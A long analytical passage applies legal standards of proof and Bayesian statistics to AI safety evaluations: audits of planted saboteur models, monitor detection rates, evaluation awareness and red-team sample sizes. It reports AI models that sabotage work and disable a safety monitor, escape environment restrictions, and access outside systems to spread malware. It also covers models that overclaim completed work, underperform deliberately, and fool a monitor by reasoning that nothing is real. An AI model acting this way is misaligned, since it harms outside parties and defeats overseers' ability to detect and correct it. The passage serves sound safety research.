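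The opposing camp treats a verdict as a decision under uncertainty. The legal scholar Richard Friedman proposed that a court should convict a defendant only if the odds of guilt are at least the harm of a false conviction divided by the harm of a false acquittal. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) apply this rule to two maxims. William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which requires odds of at least 10 to 1. Thomas Starkie's version has ninety-nine guilty people, so the odds must exceed 99 to 1.

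The odds of guilt in the prison yard are 24 to 1, which is enough for Blackstone but far too low for Starkie. Someone who refuses to convict may therefore just require higher odds. That explanation is less plausible if only one of 10,000 prisoners in the yard is innocent. Anyone who still hesitates must have a further objection or be making a mistake.

The gatecrasher case also looks less absurd once we count the errors. If the court finds against all 1,000 spectators, it is wrong about 499 of them, and if it finds for all of them, it is wrong about 501. In *Justice in epistemic gaps*, Ross (2021) draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence to consider cases in which any of several parties could have caused an injury and no evidence singles one out. A court that rejects statistics in these cases can do a serious injustice to the injured person. *Statistical Evidence*,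 an article in the *Florida State University Law Review* (not Royall's book of the same title), makes the more limited point that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly support the conclusion that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility.

Kotsoglou replies that demanding specific evidence is a political choice, not a scientific conclusion, and that it expresses respect for each person's autonomy. That may be the best defence of the criminal courts, but it doesn't apply to software. The argument from incentives is harder for supporters of the probability view to dismiss, because it also concerns accuracy. If courts start to convict spectators based on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, honest spectators lose their reason to pay and the share rises, so a rule that minimises errors for a fixed crowd may lead to more wrongdoing in the next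 one.

### The laboratory's share of the error

Forensic DNA evidence has the same structure as the bus cases, but it comes with a probability for each source of error. A laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches a sample from the crime scene. If the suspect is not the source, this report can arise in two ways. The suspect may happen to have the same profile as the real source, and the probability of this is called the random match probability (RMP). Otherwise the profiles differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory has reported a match by mistake. The probability of a mistaken match when the profiles differ is the false-positive probability (FPP).

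Thompson and colleagues assume that the laboratory always reports a true match. The probability of a report is then 1 if the suspect is the source. If he is not, it is the sum of the probabilities of the two routes, so the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion and the laboratory makes no errors, the likelihood ratio is a billion. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in 1,000, the ratio falls to about 1,000, because the denominator is then almost exactly 0.001. At that error rate, a DNA profile that cuts the chance of coincidence from one in a million to one in a billion raises the ratio only from 999 to 1,000, whereas halving the laboratory's error rate doubles it.

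The odds that the suspect is the source also depend on the other evidence. For a one-in-a-billion profile, they are:

| Odds before the DNA test | No false positives | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

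The last row might describe a "cold hit", where the police find the suspect by searching a database and have almost nothing else against him. If the false-positive probability is one in 1,000, there is a 50% chance that he did not leave the sample, even though only one person in a billion shares its profile. Yet when Thompson and colleagues wrote, many courts refused to admit a DNA match without a valid estimate of the chance of a coincidental match, and no court had ever rejected one for lacking a valid estimate of the chance of laboratory error.

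Such errors have sent people to prison. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he was released in 1997.

The statistician Peter Donnelly and Friedman argued that the relevant figure is the chance of an error that would produce a false match in the given case, not the laboratory's general error rate. This chance varies widely with the circumstances. For example, two samples can't easily be swapped if different laboratories tested them years apart, as often happens with a database search. This is the reference class problem again, with the laboratory's past tests as the class.

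Thompson and colleagues accept that the two figures differ, but argue that general rates still show what range is plausible for a particular case. Someone who wonders whether a laboratory swapped two samples would want to know whether laboratories do this once in 50 tests or once in 20,000. Details of the case can then justify a higher or lower estimate. The best source of these rates would be blind proficiency tests, in which analysts handle a sample with a known answer without realising it is a test. Most proficiency tests of the time were not blind, involved few samples, and may have been easier than real casework. One study estimated that giving each of the 150 American DNA laboratories two blind tests a year would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million in total.

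The answer is convincing, although it leaves much to judgment. An expert who dismisses the general error rate because "that error could not have happened here" has excluded only one kind of error. To keep a likelihood ratio near a billion, the expert would have to show that all the other kinds together are rarer than one in a billion, and a description of good laboratory practice cannot show that.

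The same cap applies to AI tests. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 1,375 random tasks in a row. But if the test software has one chance in 1,000 of recording no failures whatever the model does, a clean record favours a failure rate of zero over one of 1% by a factor of only about 1,000.

The philosophical accounts also disagree about DNA. Enoch and colleagues regard a match as sensitive, since the police would most probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he had been innocent. Ross notes that some writers who reject bare statistics make an exception for DNA because the chance of error is so small. Smith's condition would block a conviction based on a cold hit alone, because a coincidental match needs no explanation. With the figures above, however, a laboratory error is about a million times as likely as a coincidence, and because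 such an error would need explaining, it does not count against normic support. Under Smith's condition, the evidence is therefore insufficient because of the negligible risk of coincidence, while the serious risk of laboratory error is not counted. This is a good reason to use the condition only with a probability threshold.

### Asserting that a system is safe

These accounts are about courts, so we have to infer what they would require of a safety case. The coding model from the earlier examples shows how much those requirements differ. Suppose its developer wants to write, without qualification, that the model has no hidden aim.

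On the probability view, the odds that the claim is true have to exceed the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors. If releasing a model with a hidden aim would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the odds have to be above 1,000 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 99 to 1 before the audit and 792 to 1 after a pass, so the developer may not yet assert the claim. A second, independent audit or good evidence for a lower base rate could raise the odds enough. This view doesn't require the evidence to come from the model itself.

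Thomson's account requires evidence that is causally connected with what this model is like. The base rate of hidden aims would not count, however low, because it has no such connection. Passing an audit would count if the auditors found nothing because there was nothing to find, and so would a training method that prevents hidden aims from forming. Since the public could lose a great deal by relying on the claim that the model has no hidden aims, the developer would also have to check its guarantee very carefully.

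The sensitivity condition requires that the auditors would most probably have flagged this model if it had a hidden aim. A 90% detection rate suggests that they would, provided the model resembles the ones on which researchers measured the rate. A reader can't confirm this for this model, for the same reason that a jury can't in Joe's case. The argument from incentives is easier to apply. If a regulator approved models because 99% of similar ones were sound, a developer would gain nothing by taking care with its own. This is a strong reason to insist on evidence that would have come out differently for a worse model.

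Normic support would depend on how the test works. If auditors have a method that exposes hidden aims unless something specific goes wrong, a miss would need an explanation, so a pass supports the claim that the model has no hidden aims. A clean record on randomly chosen tasks doesn't provide this kind of support, because a model that fails 1% of tasks will pass 299 in a row about one time in 20 by luck, and luck needs no explanation. Extending the test to a million tasks would make such luck extremely improbable, but it still wouldn't need an explanation. On a strict reading of normic support, random sampling could therefore never establish that a failure rate is below 1%. Engineers would reasonably take this as an argument against the strict reading.

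A knowledge standard is the most demanding in one respect, because nobody can know something false. The developer would need evidence against each realistic way the audit could have given a wrong result, such as the model recognising the audit and changing its behaviour. A low average error rate does not address that possibility unless the models used to measure the rate could also recognise an audit and change their behaviour.

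Thomson points out that a speaker without a guarantee can still say that something is highly probable. A developer could likewise write that, at a base rate of 1%, the probability that the model has a hidden aim after the audit is 0.13%. The developer would have to defend the base rate and the audit's error rates, but would not be claiming that the model is safe.

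## Measuring an audit's error rates on models with known faults

Researchers estimate how often an audit misses hidden aims by running it on models they have deliberately made faulty. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

One team trains several models with a fault and some comparable models without it. Auditors examine all of them without knowing which have the fault, and their verdicts give estimates of the audit's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Blinding matters because auditors who know that a model is faulty will keep looking until they find something. The fault-free models are needed because an auditor could otherwise score 100% by flagging every model.

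### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI systems. A model that sabotaged this work could corrupt its successors, so Anthropic audits new models before deployment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether this audit would catch a saboteur that had not learned to hide (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026).

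The three saboteurs were trained from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. Two were trained on examples of subtle sabotage and one on examples of flagrant sabotage, such as deleting files. All three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy of it trained on documents about how Claude should behave.

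An automated auditor, itself an AI model, then put each model through the tests that Anthropic runs before a release. It set up situations for the model, using about 700 starting instructions, and scored the roughly 2,100 resulting transcripts per model for signs of misbehaviour. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

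On its own, the automated auditor identified only the flagrant saboteur. Its notes on single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two saboteurs omitted it, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, so a few transcripts showing sabotage barely changed an average over thousands. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less. The choice of benign models can therefore change the measured sensitivity as well as the false-positive rate.

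### What three out of three supports

An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. As with the 299 clean tasks, the probabilities multiply if the cases are independent, so an audit with sensitivity *s* catches all three with probability *s*³. The usual 95% lower bound is the sensitivity at which this result would have had a 5% chance:

s³ = 0.05, so s = 37%

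The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate *f*, from two benign models and no false alarms:

(1 − f)² = 0.05, so f = 78%

The counts are therefore compatible with an audit that misses 63% of saboteurs and flags 78% of benign models. At those rates, a pass would be evidence of sabotage, because it would be 2.8 times as probable for a saboteur as for a benign model. Such rates are hardly plausible for this audit, but five models are too few to rule them out. Even if the audit never raised a false alarm, a pass at a sensitivity of 37% would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 6.6%. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the sensitivity exceeds 90% has passed with a severity of 27%.

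More transcripts would make the auditor more likely to find something in a given saboteur, but they would not tighten these bounds, because sensitivity is estimated across models and there were only three. The three also shared a starting model and a training method, so an audit that catches one will probably catch the others, and they provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

| Model organisms caught in a row, with no misses | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
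|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To support a sensitivity of 90%, an audit must be tested on 29 model organisms if it catches them all, or 46 if it misses one. Training each one takes real effort, and nobody has published an exercise of the size in the last row of the table.

The counts undervalue the flags, because the researcher had transcripts of actual sabotage. In one, a saboteur model was asked to repair a crashed safety monitor and instead switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour. Such a transcript is strong evidence against a model, however few benign models the exercise included. A pass means only that nobody found such a transcript, so its weight depends entirely on how likely someone was to find one if the model was a saboteur.

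### The other exercises

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the danger that the model Claude Mythos Preview might act against the company's interests. It cites the exercise with the three saboteurs and several other exercises.

| Faulty models | Auditor | Caught | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | Human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | – |
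| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different instructed quirks | Automated only | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 that became misaligned in training | Automated, with a brief human review | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Three overt saboteurs | Human with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| The most recent model | Anthropic's alignment audit | 0 of 1 | 0% |

In the last exercise, the audit missed a model whose harmful behaviour Anthropic had chosen because it would be hard to detect, though Anthropic's separate monitoring caught the behaviour. The company considers the miss consistent with its position that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations the audit covers.

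Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in all the earlier exercises. This is true if each exercise counts once, but measuring sensitivity requires counting models or behaviours, and the audits missed three of the ten quirks. One of the three was a model's tendency to do research less well than it could, which an auditor can mistake for a lack of ability. Anthropic singles it out as relevant to the risks in its report.

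The rows add up to 15 of 19 caught, with a lower bound of 58%, if the hidden objective is counted as caught. This total does not measure the sensitivity of any single audit, because the rows mix different auditors, methods and generations of models. Only the Haiku model had been extensively optimised to make its fault hard to find, and one of the four human teams that audited it failed to find the fault.

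False alarms are even harder to count. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, the human review found highly concerning deception in all four variants. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four benign models, because of how Anthropic had trained them. If any concerning behaviour counts as a flag, the false-positive rate was 100%. The reviewers could still rank the faulty models below the benign ones. An auditor of one new model has no matched benign version to rank it against, and so needs a cut-off fixed in advance.

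### One monitor, several detection rates

Anthropic also measures the sensitivity of monitors, which are AI models that read what another model has written during its work and flag signs of harmful intent. Here the counts are larger, because each transcript is a case. The risk update reports how often one such monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and its replies, flagged items from several sets:

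| Test set | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the three overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 |
| Reasoning of models carrying out a secret side task, chosen for stealth | 96% |
| The same kind of reasoning, with open mentions of the side task removed | 97% |
| Single replies with reasoning from a model told to play a misaligned character | 72% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |

If nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is about 1.2%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1/33 at a sensitivity of 97% and 1/3.5 at 72%. Citing the 97% row instead of the 72% row in a safety case could therefore make the same pass look like evidence nine times as strong.

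Part of the difference comes from the unit of counting, because a conversation contains many replies and the monitor needs to flag only one of them. If it independently caught each reply with a probability of 72%, it would catch at least one of three 98% of the time. Another part comes from what the test sets contain. Anthropic explains that the monitor sometimes fails to flag reasoning in which the model considers a harmful action and then rejects it, which is arguably less serious to miss.

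The range is wider for a second monitor, which is also given the model's instructions. It flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Sensitivity therefore depends on the attacker as well as the monitor. A developer that quotes one of these figures in a safety case is choosing a reference class, and has to explain why the misbehaviour it fears would resemble the cases used to measure that figure.

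### Planted faults and natural ones

An error rate estimated on model organisms applies to a new model only if natural faults are about as hard to find as planted ones. Researchers have several reasons to doubt that they are.

A planted fault may be too easy to find. *AuditBench* warns that models that freely confess their fault when asked are trivial for auditors to detect and a poor substitute for concealed misalignment. The three saboteurs come close to this. In some transcripts they stated their aim in their private reasoning, and Treutlein and colleagues concede that their methods for drawing out such statements may work only on models trained in this artificial way. The models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

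Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the fault. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 80 published model organisms with the ordinary model they came from. On average, their conversation quality was 86% of the original's, and a score for how natural their reasoning looked was only 47%. Most earlier work had checked little beyond whether the planted behaviour was present. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same 80 models with a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared.

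This damage affects how well auditing tools work. The logit lens, for example, shows which words a model's internal state makes most likely partway through processing. Wang and colleagues found that, in a second collection of 19 model organisms, it revealed planted quirks better in the models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A test on damaged models would therefore understate how well this tool works. Other training methods had the opposite problem. They left traces inside the model that pointed straight to the planted behaviour, which would make those faults easier for an auditor to find than natural ones.

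The four Sonnet 4 variants are probably the best evidence available on this question. Anthropic trained them with realistic variations on its usual process, and they developed a broader misalignment without being told to misbehave. The audit identified all four, but four successes only support a sensitivity of at least 47%, and the models were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

An audit can seem more sensitive than it is if the planted faults used to test it don't represent natural ones. Suppose the coding audit catches 90% of faults that resemble the planted ones and 10% of other faults. If a quarter of natural faults are of the other kind, the actual sensitivity is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, or 70%. At a base rate of 10% and with the usual 20% false-positive rate, a pass then leaves a 4% probability of a hidden aim instead of 1.4%. Testing more planted faults would make the 90% estimate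 more precise, but it wouldn't show what share of natural faults are unlike the planted ones.

### Models that recognise the audit

Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked them which were evaluations. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% of the time and the best model 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

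These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. While working, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it without writing it down. Li and colleagues treat how often models write that they are being tested as a lower bound on how often they recognise it. The results also changed with the wording of the question and with the model that produced the real-use transcripts.

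The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the most blatant hazards may have both made the model suspect a test and been easier to refuse. In one episode the model reasoned that passing the test probably meant either refusing the task or completing it, and then completed it. Experiments are more informative. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which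 the effect differed in size and even direction between models, and one in which it was small at most.

When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common. Deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic gives more weight to its staff's monitored use of the model, because this is real use rather than a test the model could recognise. However, ordinary work seldom includes the extreme situations that auditors invent.

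Suppose a model with a hidden aim has some probability of recognising the coding audit. When it does, it behaves perfectly and the auditors never flag it. When it doesn't, they flag it 90% of the time. As before, the false-positive rate is 20% and the base rate is 10%.

| Chance that a faulty model recognises the audit | Actual sensitivity | Probability of a hidden aim after a pass |
|---|---|---|
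| 0% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 68% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 7.1% |
| 75% | 23% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 12.2% |

In the last row, a pass makes a hidden aim more probable than it was before the audit, because sound models sometimes fail through false alarms and faulty models never do. Yet an exercise using model organisms that never act on a suspicion of being tested would give a sensitivity of 90% in every row, and a larger exercise would only narrow the interval around that figure. The three overt saboteurs were not trained to recognise audits, and Treutlein and colleagues leave models with this ability to future work. Until someone audits such models, a measured sensitivity applies only to faulty models that behave the same way in an audit as elsewhere.

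### Failures that appeared in use

Real use provides a check on an audit that doesn't rely on planted faults. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

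Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Once it built such a test, the problem was easy to see. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The margin of error on the 82% figure is only about six percentage points either way, but Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, and the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic has given a similar warning about the frequencies in its audits generally, because the search targets interesting failures and tailors scenarios to particular models.

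Evaluation awareness seems to have had the opposite effect here, making the model behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. In the later tests, the model believed the situation was fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. A model that behaves worse when it believes it is in a test would inflate the failure rate measured in an audit, and it would also be dangerous in real use whenever it mistook reality for a test.

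Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it scored slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. The evaluations had ranked the two versions correctly, but they were not precise enough for anyone to act on the result.

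Anthropic also ran a newer offline monitor, intended mainly to catch sabotage, on the transcripts of three of the incidents. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's written explanation that nothing was real. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. This was a harder test than those behind the detection rates of 72% to 97% in the April report, none of which involved a model that had convinced itself its actions were harmless. Anthropic's newer monitors, which look for attempts to leave a test environment and can stop a model at once, did catch these behaviours reliably.

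*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on its environment and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

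One can't calculate a sensitivity from these cases, because nobody has counted the natural faults that testing caught, and testing may have missed others that are still undiscovered. Some of the misses were also only partial. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports, so its audits had found the tendency but not how far it would go, a difference that a binary verdict hides. None of the incidents involved a model with a hidden aim of its own, so they provide little evidence of how well audits detect saboteurs.

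The two companies' incidents give a reason to distrust a sensitivity measured on a list of known failures. Both companies have turned their incidents into tests, as they should, and will run those tests on later models before release. Their audits will now catch the same failures far more often, but these tests do not measure how often the audits will catch unfamiliar ones.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

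Many of these audits use a language model as a judge, which may give different answers when it is given the same transcript twice. Researchers can measure a judge's consistency without knowing the correct answer in any case, but consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review large sets of files and checked whether their reports were honest about how much they had read. A program determined which files each agent had opened. For the 774 runs in which the agent had skipped at least one file, a judge model classified the report as admitting the gap, omitting it or falsely claiming a complete review.

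Smyth and colleagues measured how much a single verdict depended on chance by having the judge decide each of the 774 runs eight times from identical input. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 runs (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap. This distinction doesn't affect the main finding that about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

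This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on random variation in the judge's answers, but it doesn't establish that the judge is right 97.7% of the time. If a judge consistently misreads one report in ten, its eight verdicts on each report will always agree, but they will be wrong for a tenth of the reports. Measuring that kind of error requires cases with known answers, such as the human-labelled cases that Feng and colleagues used to estimate their judge's error rates.

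Repetition helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's explanation would probably accept it again, so eight passes on that transcript would be little better than one. The automated auditor that overlooked two of the three saboteurs had the evidence in its notes but lost it when it averaged over thousands of transcripts. Running it again would have produced new transcripts but probably the same unremarkable average.

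## What a clean result shows when failures are rare

A developer can test its model on fresh tasks and count the failures. How much a long run without a failure shows depends on how rare the feared failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-query test without a failure, but it would fail about 10,000 times in a day of a billion queries.

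### The rule of three

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive an operation can't conclude that its death rate is zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n, so the surgeon can rule out death rates above about 3% at that confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for more than 30 cases.

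The rule follows from the probability of a clean run, (1 − p)^n. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful requests, which developers use to check that a model refuses them. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in one such set, AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. This bound excludes only higher rates. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would also have a clean run 59% of the time.

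An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. Suppose a company's current model failed 20 times in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.2%, and its new model completed 520 tasks without a failure. If the company uses the upper bound of 0.57% as the new model's failure rate, it will keep the old model, although nothing in the record suggests that the new one is worse.

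### Unsafe and acceptable models

A clean run is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been less likely to produce it than an acceptable one. Kaur writes q1 for the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 for the same chance with an acceptable model. For n independent trials:

likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

With a single trial, this is the likelihood ratio of a pass in the coding audit, with q1 as the sensitivity and q0 as the false-positive rate. For a set of prompts, q1 and q0 are the two models' failure rates. Kaur mostly assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. The table uses that assumption.

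| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it has a clean run of 520 | Likelihood ratio of that run | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1/14 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

If the failure rate is 1%, a clean run on the 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from an assumed 50% to about 7%. At 0.1%, the probability falls only to 44%, and at 0.01% it hardly changes. Kaur cites the 1% result against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and those critics are wrong about common kinds of harm.

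She also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure, and says that at a rate of 1% the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence. In 520 trials, an unsafe model would fail about five times on average and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure therefore also favours the acceptable model, with a ratio of about 1/7, though less strongly than a clean run does. At a rate of 0.1%, one failure favours the unsafe model by a factor of 1.5, which is stronger evidence than a clean run would give for the acceptable model. A clean record still cannot cancel a known failure, because one reproducible example proves that the model can produce the dangerous output.

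### How much evidence a decision needs

The ratio of 1/100 in the table's last column comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Deployment has the lower expected cost if the probability that the model is unsafe, multiplied by L, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable. The odds that it is unsafe must therefore be at most 1/L after the test. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the test is good enough if:

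likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

This is Friedman's rule for convicting a defendant, applied to a model. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as costly as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 1/100 or lower. Solving the clean-run formula for n gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(required ratio) / ln[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]

The formula gives 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. A harm that is 100 times rarer requires about 100 times as many trials because the logarithm in the denominator is nearly proportional to the failure rate.

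These sample sizes depend heavily on how often the acceptable model is assumed to fail. If the unsafe model fails in 1% of trials and the acceptable model never fails, 459 clean trials would be enough. If the acceptable model failed 90% as often as the unsafe one, the developer would need about 4,560. The prior odds matter even more. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and a cost ratio of 100, the required likelihood ratio is 0.99, and two clean trials are enough. The decision then rests almost entirely on the prior, so the developer has to defend the prior instead of the test.

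Keeping the cost ratio at 100 for every failure rate is also questionable. A model that insults one user in 10,000 does less damage than one that insults one in 100, so a developer could accept weaker evidence about it. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the ratio should probably be far above 100, which would require even more trials.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

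### High attack success rates

Red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that worked. A high rate against earlier models suggests that the attacks are powerful, but it isn't enough to show that a model that resists them is safe. In Kaur's formula, the success rate against unsafe models is q1, and the strength of the evidence also depends on q0. She illustrates this with invented rates for a red-team campaign, meaning one complete effort to break a model.

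| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Likelihood ratio after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 1/59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1/1.5 | 1/7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The red team breaks 90% of unsafe models in every row. In the last row it breaks acceptable models just as often, so its failure gives no evidence about which kind of model it attacked. With the rates in the first row, one failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. A developer can therefore gain more from attacks that distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones than from more prompts.

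A red team can estimate q1 on model organisms. Measuring q0 is harder because the team needs models it knows to be acceptable. Where there is no estimate of q0, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, since a higher q0 makes a failed campaign weaker evidence.

An attack success rate can also mean different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates can be meaningfully compared only if they measure comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Some researchers try each attack once, while others try it many times and keep the most harmful answer. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 39% of the time. Someone who compared these two figures could conclude that one model is far more vulnerable than another, even though both figures describe the same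 model.

### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's sample sizes both assume independent trials. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for such similarity with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are as informative as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

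Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the probability of a clean run. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is lower than 2% but still twice the uncorrected figure.

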